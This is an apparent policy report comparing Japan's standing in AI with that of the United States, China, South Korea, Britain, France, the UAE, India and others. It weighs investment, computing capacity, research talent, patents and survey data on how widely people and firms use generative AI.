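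These statistics make Japan look weaker than it is because they cover outside investment in young companies and leave out what established firms spend on their own projects. Large firms such as NTT, NEC and SoftBank develop most of Japan's language models. China's total is also too low, because it leaves out much of the money from state investment funds and what Alibaba and Tencent spend on their models from their own revenue. The gap between Japan and the United States is too large for any plausible correction to close, but the tenfold gap between Japan and China is much less certain.

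### SoftBank and OpenAI

SoftBank Group, the largest Japanese investor in AI, puts most of its money into the United States. The group is Masayoshi Son's investment company and controls the telecoms company SoftBank. It invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2025 and agreed in February 2026 to invest another $30 billion during the year, which would bring its total investment in the company to $64.6 billion and its stake to about 13%. That total is 10.4 trillion yen, more than eight times METI's AI and chip budget for fiscal 2026.

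SoftBank is also a founding partner in Stargate, a programme to build American data centres for OpenAI. Its announced cost is $500 billion, most of which would come from lenders and other investors. SoftBank's energy subsidiary is to run a $33 billion gas power plant in Ohio, one of the first projects under Japan's promise to invest $550 billion in the United States.

The telecoms company's projects in Japan are far smaller. It bought its part of the Sharp factory in Sakai for about 100 billion yen, planned to spend 150 billion on AI computing in 2024 and 2025, and estimated that the first stage of its Hokkaido data centre would cost 65 billion. Together these come to about 315 billion yen, or $2 billion, some of which METI is paying. The group's investment in OpenAI alone is 33 times as large. In 2025 SoftBank also said it would spend $3 billion a year on OpenAI's products for use across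 its companies, more than the three Japanese projects combined.

Investment statistics usually assign money to the country where the recipient is based, so the $30 billion that SoftBank invested in 2025 counts as American. That money could account for about a tenth of the American total. Sorting by the investor's nationality would give Japan more than $30 billion, well above the $12.4 billion that Chinese AI companies received.

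Japan arguably deserves some credit for SoftBank's investment in OpenAI. SoftBank could invest any profits from OpenAI in Japan. It also has a joint venture with OpenAI to sell AI to Japanese businesses, and may learn about new products before its competitors. Nothing in Japan could have absorbed $60 billion of AI investment, so the deal probably did not deprive a Japanese laboratory of funding.

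SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI gives Japan little control over the company. SoftBank cannot decide where OpenAI puts its computers or whom it serves, and OpenAI must obey American law whoever owns its shares. If the US government restricted Japan's access, SoftBank would keep its stake, but that would not give Japanese users access. SoftBank has also borrowed heavily to pay for the shares, including a $40 billion bridge loan in 2026, so a fall in OpenAI's value could leave it with less to spend in Japan. The investment should count towards Japan's wealth and perhaps its influence, but hardly at all towards a rank based on what the country can build and run.

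In slides from November 2025, METI showed that many Japanese companies had expanded abroad since the financial crisis while their investment at home stayed flat. SoftBank is an extreme example. Japan's capital stock grew by 0.66% a year from 1995 to 2022, compared with 1.92% in the United States. South Korea's grew by 3.93% a year from 2000 to 2022. METI found that Japan's productivity had grown at a similar rate to that of other rich countries, but that its economy had grown more slowly, mainly because of weak investment.

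### Noetra's subsidy in proportion

Noetra's full subsidy of 1 trillion yen over five years is worth $6.2 billion. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, OpenAI loses the equivalent of Noetra's entire subsidy in

6.2 ÷ 10.9 × 92 ≈ 52 days

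OpenAI's loss understates the difference in spending because it excludes costs covered by revenue. The company also took in about $10 billion in the quarter, so its operating costs were roughly $21 billion, or $6.2 billion about every 27 days.

Cloud companies spend even more on buildings and machines. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025 and said in February 2026 that it would spend $175 billion to $185 billion in 2026. China's Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan ($17 billion at 7.1 yuan to the dollar) on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025.

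| | Amount | Period | Time to reach $6.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noetra, maximum subsidy | $6.2 billion | five years | five years |
| METI, AI and chips | $7.7 billion | fiscal 2026 | 294 days |
| Alibaba, AI and cloud infrastructure | about $17 billion | year to September 2025 | about 133 days |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating loss | $10.9 billion | one quarter of 2026 | 52 days |
| Alphabet, capital expenditure | $91.4 billion | 2025 | 25 days |

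These sums pay for different things. Alphabet's data centres also run its search engine and YouTube and serve outside customers, and much of OpenAI's spending goes on answering users' questions. Noetra has no such business to support, and its 44 investors add private money to the subsidy. The weak yen also makes Japanese sums look small in dollars. Roughly 95 yen buys in Japan what a dollar buys in the United States, and at that rate the subsidy would be about $10.5 billion. That rate is better for comparing engineers' salaries, but the market rate applies to Nvidia's chips, which will probably take a large part of the money.

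In the working group's first paper, the Cabinet Office and METI argued that AI competition is shifting from scale to "integration", meaning combining models with factory data, control technology and machines. The argument is convenient for a country with less money, and the robot data gap suggests that integration is expensive too. But a company can develop good models with far less money than OpenAI spends. Z.ai, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind the American leaders in June, had raised roughly $2 billion by January 2026, including the proceeds of its Hong Kong listing that month. Noetra's grant for its first year alone is larger, at $2.4 billion.

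## Researchers, engineers and everyday use of AI

Japan has far fewer leading AI researchers than the United States or China, although it does much better on patents. Its people and firms also use AI less, but in the year to early 2026 they closed about half or more of the gap with the United States.

### Papers, people and movement

Citations are one measure of research talent. Researchers at American institutions helped write 46 of the 100 most cited AI papers of 2024, and researchers at Chinese institutions helped write 41, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The report charts ten places, the last of which is India with four papers. Japan is not on the chart, so it probably had four or fewer.

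Country counts based on a sample of 100 papers can change sharply from year to year. Australia's rose from two to 14 in one year. Companies also publish less than they did, with 19 of the top papers in 2022 and six in 2024, so the counts understate the strength of a country whose best researchers work in laboratories that publish little. This probably affects the United States most.

Stanford HAI also reports a count by the data company Zeki, which identifies people from visible work such as papers, datasets and models. For 2025, Zeki counted 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States and about 6,280 in Japan, a ratio of 35 to one. Japan ranks 15th of the 21 countries charted, just behind Singapore, which has a twentieth of Japan's population. Zeki does not cover China.

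The Japanese figure is probably too low. Stanford's patent data imply about 5,300 new AI patents for Japan in 2024 alone, and most patents have more than one inventor, though some of these patents may belong to foreign companies. Engineers who work inside large firms and publish little in English are easy to miss in such a count.

Japan already ranks third, the position it wants, on one patent measure. It received 6.9% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2024, behind the United States (51.9%) and China (29.8%) and ahead of South Korea and the whole of Europe. But inventors mostly cite patents from their own country, and a total that goes back to 2010 favours countries with older work. South Korea ranked third in new AI patents in 2024, with about 7,400, and Japan ranked fourth.

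China's strength in AI comes from the people it educates. The think tank MacroPolo traced the top fifth of authors at the 2022 NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. About 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and only 28% in China. In late 2025 the Carnegie Endowment found that, of 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one. But a 2025 Hoover Institution study found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's main papers had never studied or worked abroad.

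Zeki also tracks movement between countries. In 2025 the United States gained a net 26 leading authors and inventors a month, down from a peak of about 325 in 2022. India lost 17 a month and Canada seven. Japan's net flow was zero, which could mean that hardly anyone moved or that arrivals and departures cancelled out. Net flow also counts a famous professor and a junior developer equally. Even the American gain adds about 0.14% a year to the number already there, so these flows would take a long time to change the ranking.

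| | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers in the 100 most cited, 2024 | probably 4 or fewer | 46 | 41 |
| Leading authors and inventors, 2025 | about 6,280 | 220,520 | not covered |
| Net movement per month, 2025 | 0 | +26 | not covered |
| New AI patents, 2024 | about 5,300 | about 15,900 | about 98,000 |
| Share of AI patent citations, 2010–24 | 6.9% | 51.9% | 29.8% |

### Why Japan has so few leading researchers

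Low pay is the most common explanation, and the difference is large. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic advertised research jobs at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year before shares, and The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's share awards at about $1.5 million per employee. NEC made news in 2019 by offering outstanding young researchers more than 10 million yen, which is now about $62,000. After adjusting for Japan's lower prices, the American salaries are still three to five times as high.

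Despite low pay, Zeki finds no net loss of people from Japan, so pay is not the only factor in where they work. Low pay seems to hurt Japan mainly by giving foreign researchers little reason to come.

Japan also has a shortage of doctoral students. It awards about 125 doctorates a year per million people, compared with about 285 in the United States and more than 300 in South Korea. New doctoral students fell from about 18,000 in 2003 to just over 14,000 in 2022 and have recovered only slightly since. Many Japanese companies pay a new employee with a doctorate little more than one with a master's degree. The education ministry wants to triple the 2020 rate of doctorates per head by 2040.

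China awards more than 80,000 doctorates a year, about five times Japan's total, although this is only about 60 per million people. In AI, Japan's problem is more a shortage of specialists than their level of education. By Zeki's count, 35.7% of AI specialists in Japan have a doctorate, compared with 42.0% in the United States and 25.8% in Germany.

The Liberal Democratic Party complains that Japan still relies on "membership-based employment", in which a company hires graduates for no particular job, moves them between departments and raises their pay with age. In a large firm run this way, a 28-year-old specialist who could lead a research group has to wait for promotion or leave. The system also affects where engineers work. Only about a quarter of Japan's IT specialists are employed by companies outside the IT industry, compared with about two thirds in the United States, so a Japanese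 manufacturer that wants to use AI often has to hire a contractor. Some firms are changing. Fujitsu now sets pay by job and is ending its yearly intake of graduates on uniform terms.

Poor English is a weaker explanation than it sounds. The language school company EF ranked Japan 92nd and China 91st of 116 countries for English in 2024, though it tests volunteers online, so the exact ranks mean little. China can fill its laboratories with Chinese speakers, while Japan has less than a tenth of China's population and needs foreigners more. Even a foreign researcher who can work in English may struggle with a lease, a school or a grant application in Japan. Language probably also keeps some Japanese researchers at home, which would help explain the zero net flow.

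Immigration law is the smallest obstacle to recruiting researchers from abroad. Since April 2023, a researcher with a master's degree and a salary of at least 20 million yen has been able to get a highly skilled visa without the usual points test, and permanent residence after a year. Few countries offer better terms, and in September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B work visas. But the salary threshold is twice what NEC offered its top young researchers, so low pay also limits how many researchers can use the visa.

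Two recent decisions, however, make it harder for foreigners to start companies or fund doctoral study in Japan. In October 2025 Japan raised the capital that a foreign founder normally needs for a business visa from 5 million to 30 million yen. From fiscal 2027 the education ministry will limit living allowances under SPRING, its main programme for doctoral students, to Japanese citizens. About 40% of the recipients in fiscal 2024 were foreign, most of them Chinese.

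### Foreign laboratories and public money

Some excellent researchers choose to work in Tokyo. The founders of Sakana AI, which is based there, include David Ha, who used to work at Google, and Llion Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo in April 2024, Microsoft opened a research laboratory there that November, and Anthropic opened an office in October 2025.

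These openings are better evidence that Japan is a good market than that it is a research centre. The OpenAI and Anthropic offices mainly sell to Japanese customers and support them, while Microsoft's laboratory does research, including on AI for robots. New companies are a better sign, and Stanford HAI counts 444 newly funded AI companies in Japan from 2013 to 2025, about 50 more than it had counted to 2024. China added 161 in 2025 and the United States added 1,953.

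The government's largest promise came in June 2025, when it announced a package of 100 billion yen (about $620 million) to attract researchers from abroad in all fields. Tohoku University, which receives money from the state's university endowment, planned to spend about 30 billion yen on some 500 researchers over five years. That is

30 billion ÷ 500 ÷ 5 = 12 million yen

per researcher per year, or about $75,000. It is enough to hire a good young scientist but would not tempt many people away from an American AI company.

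In the July plan, the Cabinet Office promises to secure top AI researchers through "improvements in treatment and living environments". It assigns the task to itself and two other ministries but sets no budget for it. Results are hard to see so far, as Zeki's figures show no net gain but cover only the first six months after the June 2025 package.

### How many people and firms use AI

The newest official comparison is in the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' yearly white paper, *令和8年版 情報通信白書* (2026). The ministry asked whether respondents had ever used a generative AI service at work or in daily life, so someone who tried ChatGPT once counts as a user. In January and February 2026 it surveyed 1,236 people in Japan and 624 each in the United States, Germany and China, all aged 15 to 69 and drawn from web panels.

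| | Japan | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who have used it, fiscal 2023 | 9.1% | 46.3% | 56.3% |
| Fiscal 2024 | 26.7% | 68.8% | 81.2% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 58.8% | 75.6% | 93.6% |
| Fiscal 2025, ages 20–69 only | 52.2% | 74.4% | 93.1% |
| People who use it almost daily, fiscal 2025 | 17.6% | 36.2% | 39.8% |
| Firms using it for at least one task, fiscal 2024 | 55.2% | 90.6% | 95.8% |
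| Fiscal 2025 | 86.4% | 90.9% | 98.1% |
| Firms with no organised effort, fiscal 2025 | 27.0% | 1.4% | 2.6% |

The ministry's earlier surveys support the Cabinet Office's admission that the gap in use had widened by 2025. Japan trailed the United States by 37 points in fiscal 2023 and 42 in fiscal 2024. The gap narrowed in the newest survey. According to MLex's *Japan's AI adoption improves, but remains behind peers* (2026), the ministry released that survey on July 24, ten days after the date on the plan.

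Part of the jump comes from the ministry's decision to include teenagers for the first time, since 91.7% of Japanese teenagers had used generative AI. Among people aged 20 to 69, the American lead over Japan was still only 22 points, about half what it was the year before. China's lead fell from 55 points to 41. Some catching up was inevitable, because usage has little room to grow in a country where more than nine in ten people have tried AI.

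The percentages are probably too high. The ministry surveyed equal numbers in each age group, so teenagers made up a sixth of the Japanese sample, though they are only about 7% of the population in the surveyed age range. Weighting each group by its real size lowers Japan's 58.8% to roughly 54%. The survey was also conducted online, and people who answer web surveys spend more time online than others. In a government survey at the end of 2025, only 46.2% of high school students who used the internet had tried generative AI, according to Jiji Press' *46 Pct of Japanese High School Students Use Generative AI* (2026), half the ministry's figure for nearly the same age group. The article *10代中心 55％に利用者急増 内閣府消費者委員会生成 AI調査* (2026) reports that 55% of 30,001 people aged ten and over used generative AI in February 2026. That survey was much larger than the ministry's but was also conducted online.

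The American figure has the same problem. Stanford HAI cites research that puts the share of American adults using generative AI at 56%, about 20 points below the ministry's result. It also publishes Microsoft's estimates, which are based on activity on Microsoft's own software and adjusted for its market share. For the second half of 2025, Microsoft estimated use at 28.3% in the United States, 24th in the world, and below 26.5% in both Japan and China, which were outside the top 30. These estimates probably miss much of Chinese people's use of Chinese phone apps. The sources all disagree on levels, so the ministry's trend, which comes from the same questions each year, is more useful than any single percentage.

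Japan is further behind in regular use. About 30% of Japanese users turn to AI almost every day, compared with 48% in the United States and 43% in China. That works out to 17.6% of all Japanese respondents, including those who have never used AI, which is less than half the American share. Of the Japanese who had never used a text service such as ChatGPT, 38.8% said they did not know how, compared with 18.5% in the United States. This lack of knowledge should be fairly easy to fix.

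Firms appear to have caught up faster. The ministry found that 86.4% of Japanese firms used generative AI for at least one kind of work, only 4.5 percentage points below American firms. But it surveyed managers only at firms that had at least ten employees and had already begun to digitalise, and more than two thirds of the 515 firms were large. The figure also excludes the 7.4% of managers who did not know their firm's AI policy. If none of those managers' firms used AI, the figure would be 80%.

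Much of this use is shallow. About 71% of the Japanese firms used AI for meeting minutes and emails, and 42% used it for manufacturing and production, but only 6% had redesigned their production processes around it. More than a quarter had no organised effort, and among small and medium-sized firms the share was 45.6%. In a separate survey of more than 1,100 Japanese companies, only 36% used AI at the level of the business itself (入谷, 2026, *「企業IT利活用動向調査2026」から見る日本企業のDX、AI活用、ランサムウェア被害の実態*).

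The ministry concludes that AI use in Japan remains low by comparison but is advancing steadily. "Steadily" understates the growth in the number of users but is about right for what firms do with AI.

### The argument for spreading AI

The ruling party wrote in April that the main competition had moved to "a race for societal diffusion", meaning the spread of AI through industry, government and daily life. It expects how fast and widely this happens to determine "the rise and fall of nations". In July, the Cabinet Office similarly ranked the ability to use AI above the ability to develop models.

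In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain most from a general technology when engineers in many industries learn to use it, wherever it was invented. One of his cases is Japan, which led the world in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s, when many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding attributes its failure to do so largely to America's much wider pool of people trained in computing. The Liberal Democratic Party is also concerned about adoption, and wants Japanese firms to take up AI faster than they did earlier digital technology.

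Japan also has more to gain from using AI than most countries. A nursing home that cannot find staff benefits even from a year-old model, but an excellent Japanese model helps only if nursing homes use it.

The government's own forecast is much more cautious than its rhetoric. The Cabinet Office cites a projection that faster adoption will raise the growth of productivity by 0.2 percentage points. If that extra growth lasts for 14 years, the economy will be

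1.002¹⁴ ≈ 1.028

times as large as it would otherwise have been. A gain of nearly 3% is worth having, but it would not change Japan's place among nations. The forecast may be too low, since it is hard to predict what AI agents will do, but then the benefits would rise for every other country that uses them.

Rates of use are also a poor guide to a country's power in AI. Microsoft estimates that the United Arab Emirates has the highest rate in the world, at 64.0%, followed by Singapore at 60.9%, and that the United States ranks below Hungary. The United States is still more powerful in AI than Hungary because its companies own the models and chips that Hungary, the Emirates and Singapore use.

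Spreading AI through society strengthens the economy, but it also deepens dependence on foreign models unless firms can switch models. For a security strategy, this is the most serious objection. Each Japanese firm that rebuilds its work around an American model becomes more productive but harder to run without that model. The Cabinet Office tells organisations to use highly capable frontier AI to find weaknesses in their software before attackers do, and the best models for this are foreign. The developers of those models could decide to serve their own government first.

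The Cabinet Office partly avoids this problem by defining the ability to put AI to work as including computing power, electricity, skilled people and data. Its argument therefore separates using AI from building it less sharply than the slogan suggests. The problem is more serious for the party's version, which makes diffusion the main contest, because Japan is losing that contest too. In the ministry's survey, Japan came last of the four countries in use by both people and firms.

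The gap is widest in combining AI with firms' own data, where the government's strategy needs Japan to be strong. In the ministry's survey of what firms had put in place for generative AI, 24.5% of firms in Japan said they had trained it on company data or built a database for it to consult, compared with 57.2% in the United States and 73.0% in China.

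## The other contenders for third place

South Korea's government already considers the country third. In August 2026, three months before Japan's draft, Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said that new Korean models had narrowed the gap with the world's best and strengthened the country's place in the top three, behind the United States and China (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Britain, France, the United Arab Emirates and India also have a case for third place, each based on a different layer of the AI stack.

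### South Korea

South Korea's official policy is to join the top three in AI. On December 2, its parliament approved a 2027 budget of 29.7 trillion won for the science ministry, including 9.4 trillion won (about $7 billion) for AI, as 김 (2026) reports in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*. Japan's economy is more than twice as large, but its AI budget for fiscal 2026 was about $5.8 billion, including the previous supplementary budget. The two governments define AI spending differently, but South Korea is probably spending more relative to the size of its economy.

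The best-known programme is a knockout competition to build a national foundation model. The ministry launched it in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). It chose five teams and required them to train their models from scratch, and it lends them chips. *美中稱霸全球AI市場 韓國K-AI四大企業競逐核心模型* (吳, 2026) reports that the ministry also offers the teams unpublished data from defence, diplomacy and public administration, and puts the budget at 530 billion won through 2027. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. It later admitted Motif Technologies, a start-up founded in 2025, but dropped it in August. LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage are still competing, and the ministry expects to pick two finalists in February 2027.

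Motif had the best model of the four. Its Motif 3 scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability, while Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31, according to *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026). The ministry itself said Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and was the strongest model from any country other than the United States and China. But benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points in the August round. Experts awarded 35 and users 25, and Ryu said Motif had done worse than the others on usability and practical application. Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores, but was not reinstated.

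There is a reasonable case for the ministry's choice, since it wants models that companies and public offices will use, and SK Telecom already has many customers. But that leaves South Korea's claim to have the world's third-best models dependent on a start-up that the national programme rejected. The three developers still in the programme are about level with Japan's. Sakana AI's Namazu Small would score roughly 36, judging by the related Nvidia model. On the scale the index used at the start of 2026, the first American models to reach 47 came out in November 2025. That would put Motif about nine months behind the leaders and Japan's developers about nineteen months behind.

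The government has since decided that the competition isn't enough. Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament in October that the country needed a separate frontier project to deal with cybersecurity threats and unsolved scientific problems, Lee (2026) reports in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*. Officials had seen from Anthropic's Claude Mythos how quickly frontier models were improving. They also worried about losing access to such models, as Park (2026) describes in *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model*.

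The frontier project is due to start in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of state money, a sum the ministry had announced in September, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). That is more than Noetra's $2.4 billion for its first year. The state will invest in return for shares, and the participating companies must match its money. Of the total, 800 billion won is for training data and 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. If these are single Rubins like the ones Noetra has ordered, they amount to

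10,000 × 17.5 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 88,000 H100-equivalents

or a little over a third of Noetra's site. But the price looks odd. It comes to $290,000 a chip, while the estimate for Noetra's whole site, building included, works out at about $160,000. Either the Korean sum covers years of running costs, or officials are counting each board of two Rubins and one processor as a single chip, in which case the capacity is twice as large.

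Even 88,000 would be a very large increase. The ministry promised the competition's teams about 1,000 Blackwell chips in the second half of 2026, equivalent to roughly 2,500 H100s. South Korean companies plan to buy far more. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a plan with Nvidia for more than 260,000 chips, most of which would go to Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver over several years. If all were Blackwells, they would be equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, three times Japan's estimated total at the end of 2025.

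Despite its name, the frontier project's stated aim is only to compete with the leading Chinese open models. Two Korean academics doubt that the government can run both programmes. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and ministries to use whichever model is stronger, which would leave the competition's winners with few customers. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University wants the government to specify what the frontier model should achieve and by when, because next year's frontier will be different from today's.

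South Korea also competes with Japan in physical AI. It has 1,220 industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, the highest density in the world, and a target of 20 trillion won of investment in manufacturing AI, according to EconoTimes' *South Korea Targets Top-Three AI Status as Model Output Trails Rivals*. Japan's robot density was 446 in earlier figures. Hyundai owns most of Boston Dynamics, the American company that makes Atlas, so Atlas, one of the leading humanoid robots, would count as South Korean if robots were counted by owner.

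South Korea's weak points are private investment and talent. Its AI companies raised $1.78 billion in 2025, and Stanford HAI, using data from Zeki, counts 5,960 leading authors and inventors there. Both figures are close to Japan's. South Korea also lost about two of these people a month in 2025. It is ahead of Japan mainly because it has done more with similar resources.

### The United Kingdom

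Britain attracts the most private AI investment after the United States and China. Its AI companies raised $5.90 billion in 2025, and investors funded 172 new ones, 11 more than in China, according to Stanford HAI. Zeki counts 34,370 leading authors and inventors in Britain. More than half have doctorates, the highest share of any country Zeki covers. In 2025 Britain gained about five of these authors and inventors a month, more than any country except the United States.

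The British government wants the country to make AI as well as buy it, but has not set a target rank. In 2026 it created a £500 million sovereign AI fund, which offers start-ups capital and time on public supercomputers. It is also spending £180 million on research contracts that make the state an early customer. 김 describes the first two contracts, from December. Doubleword will spend 18 months reducing the cost of running models on the national computers, and will compare open-weight and closed models for government work. Arondite will make it possible to add different AI models to existing defence systems without replacing those systems. Japan's government also plans to be an early buyer of robots, but Britain has gone further in buying from small AI firms.

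Britain's main problem is that Google owns DeepMind, which it bought in 2014. DeepMind's London researchers now help to build Google's Gemini models. Stanford HAI credits Britain with one notable model in 2025 and Google with 12. Counting four of Google's as British would put Britain level with South Korea, which has five. Britain still benefits from DeepMind's salaries, taxes and former employees, many of whom start companies in London. But Google decides where the models run and who may use them, and it must comply with American export rules.

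In chips, the foreign owner is the Japanese company SoftBank. It has a stake in Arm and owns Graphcore, a Bristol maker of AI processors that it bought in 2024.

Computing is Britain's weakest layer. Its largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, slightly fewer than Japan's ABCI 3.0. Nvidia said in September 2025 that its partners would install up to 120,000 Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, in Britain by the end of 2026. Most of that capacity would serve American companies such as Microsoft. British industry also pays some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world.

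### France

France's Mistral AI is the best-known developer of general models outside the United States and China. Its annualized revenue was about $400 million around the end of 2025, compared with $25 billion for OpenAI and $53 million for China's Z.ai, according to a Stanford HAI chart. Z.ai's models are stronger, so Mistral's commercial success must come partly from customers who want a European supplier. A Japanese developer could hope for similar demand at home. But according to the South Korean ministry, Mistral's best model scored lower in August than Motif 3, which scored 47.

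President Emmanuel Macron wants France to be Europe's AI hub, and cheap low-carbon electricity is the best reason to put data centres there. France gets about two thirds of its power from nuclear reactors and in 2024 exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, an average of 10 gigawatts. That would run seven or eight sites the size of Colossus 2. Japan imports most of its fuel and has no comparable surplus.

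In February 2025 Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment. All of it was to be private, as Science|Business' *State of AI 2025* points out, and the largest part, €30 billion to €50 billion, was to come from the United Arab Emirates for a single campus. French AI companies raised $4.36 billion in 2025, nearly half of it in one funding round for Mistral. The French state's spending looks small. Stanford HAI's chapter on policy finds $320 million of public AI contracts between 2013 and 2024, a fifth of Britain's total.

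Mistral is mainly European-owned. Its largest outside shareholder is ASML, the Dutch maker of chip scanners, and the two companies agreed at a Paris summit on December 2 to work together to secure computing capacity for advanced models. But France has few AI chips of its own, and Mistral trains on Nvidia's. France also depends on one developer, so its claim to third place in models would largely disappear if Mistral fell behind or a foreign company bought it.

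### The United Arab Emirates

The Emirates wants to be a world leader in AI by 2031 and is trying to get there with computing. Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is to have a gigawatt of power. The Emirati company G42 is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. If the gigawatt covers the whole site and the chips are as efficient as those in Colossus 2, the capacity would be

1,000 ÷ 1.4 × 1,180 ≈ 840,000 H100-equivalents

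and with Rubins it could be about 1.7 million. The site is part of a planned campus of five gigawatts, which Epoch AI lists for 2030 with a peak speed equal to about 20 million H100s. Epoch marks that plan as uncertain.

Even the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would exceed all the AI computing capacity in Japan several times over. But American companies will operate the campus with G42, and OpenAI will use much of the capacity. The chips also need American export licences. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42, and it could refuse the next application. Stargate UAE might put the Emirates third in the world for computing capacity by location, though a ranking by control would count the campus towards America's lead.

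The site is also exposed to war. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Emirates. Insurers and customers will take that risk into account, though the government's sovereign wealth funds can accept risks that a private investor would not.

The Emirates has its own models, the Falcon series from a state institute in Abu Dhabi. In mid-2023 Falcon briefly led a widely used ranking of open models, but has since dropped well behind the Chinese ones. The country gains two or three leading authors and inventors a month but has only 3,090, about half as many as Japan. The Emirates does better at using AI. In 2025, 2.87% of its job advertisements listed AI skills, a higher share than in the United States or Britain, according to The National's *UAE among top nations in AI adoption and talent retention* (2026). In November the government named the first partners for a project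 to spread AI agents through its offices.

The United Arab Emirates has money, gas and friendly relations with Washington, and could pass Japan within a year or two in the amount of computing power it hosts. It has no similarly quick way to catch up in skilled workers or chipmaking.

### India

India has more leading AI authors and inventors than any country except the United States and perhaps China. Zeki counts 50,460, eight times as many as in Japan. Only 18.5% have a doctorate, about half the Japanese share, and India loses more of these authors and inventors each month than any other country Zeki covers. India's very large domestic market gives developers a reason to build for Indian languages that American laboratories serve poorly. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in February 2026 that he wanted India among the top three AI powers, which is also the aim of Japan and South Korea.

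By August the government's IndiaAI Mission had chosen 20 model projects from 506 proposals. Twelve are large models that handle more than text, and eight are small language models that cost less to run. The mission's total budget, which also has to cover chips, data and training courses, is just over 103 billion rupees (about $1.2 billion when the Cabinet approved it in 2024). That is half of what Noetra received for its first year, and it is spread over many more developers. The best-known result is a model with 105 billion parameters that Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, trained from scratch and released in early 2026. It is larger than most recent Japanese models but far from the frontier.

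Indian AI companies raised $4.09 billion in 2025, nearly four times as much as Japanese ones. American cloud companies are spending much more than that on their own data centres in India. Microsoft alone has promised $17.5 billion, and *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as operators of Indian cloud regions. India therefore has the same problem of foreign ownership as Japan, on a larger scale.

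India is weakest in chips. Perhaps a fifth of the world's chip designers work there, mostly for American companies, but the country's first chip factories are for assembly and older generations of chips. India is a more serious candidate for third place in 2035 than in 2026.

### Six countries with narrower claims

In October, Boston Consulting Group published a comparison of how ready more than 75 economies are for AI, based on 33 indicators. According to 김, the top group consists of the United States, China, Britain, Canada, Singapore and, for the first time, South Korea and Japan. It does not include France, India or the United Arab Emirates.

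Canada has 31,450 leading authors and inventors, and its AI companies raised $4.28 billion in 2025, almost as much as France's. It educated or employed several founders of modern AI. Cohere, a Toronto company that partners with Fujitsu, builds its own models. But Canada's best people tend to move to American companies, and it has neither a leading model nor a major role in chips. Canada has a serious claim to third place in research, but its overall claim is weaker than Britain's, for much the same reasons.

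Germany has the strongest case of these six. It has 48,520 authors and inventors, and Zeiss and Trumpf make the mirrors and lasers that ASML needs to build its EUV scanners. Siemens, SAP and the carmakers have the kind of industrial data that Japan is relying on. The state signed $206.6 million of AI contracts in 2024, two fifths of its total since 2013. But Germany lacks a competitive general model. Aleph Alpha, its best hope, gave up competing with the largest ones in 2024.

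Israel's companies raised $3.58 billion, a large sum for a country of ten million people. Engineers there design the networking chips that link Nvidia's processors, but Nvidia has owned that business since it bought Mellanox in 2020. Israel is too small to rank third in computing or people.

Singapore has ruled itself out as a contender. The head of its Economic Development Board's office in Seoul said in November that the country was not a suitable place to develop frontier models. Singapore invites foreign companies to test AI in its industries and then sell it elsewhere. That approach and the world's second-highest number of AI authors and inventors per head explain why it does so well in indices.

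Saudi Arabia resembles the Emirates of a few years ago. Its sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, a company that plans to build data centres, models and applications. Washington approved up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips for Humain on the same day it approved G42's. Saudi Arabia has 3,430 authors and inventors, so it depends even more than Japan on outside expertise, and it is building less computing capacity than Abu Dhabi.

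Taiwan is the hardest to rank. It would be ahead of China if only chipmaking counted, but its AI companies attract little private investment, it has no internationally competitive general model, and a blockade could stop its exports and cut off much of its electricity.

### Counting the European Union as one

If counted as one contender, the European Union would change the order more than any single country. Stanford HAI puts private AI investment in Europe at $20.9 billion in 2025, or about $15 billion without Britain. That remainder includes some investment in Switzerland and Norway, which are outside the EU. It is more than China's $12.4 billion, although the Chinese figure omits much state money. The eight EU members in Zeki's data together have 120,500 leading authors and inventors, more than half the American number and 19 times Japan's. ASML, which is based in the EU, controls the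 tightest bottleneck in chipmaking equipment.

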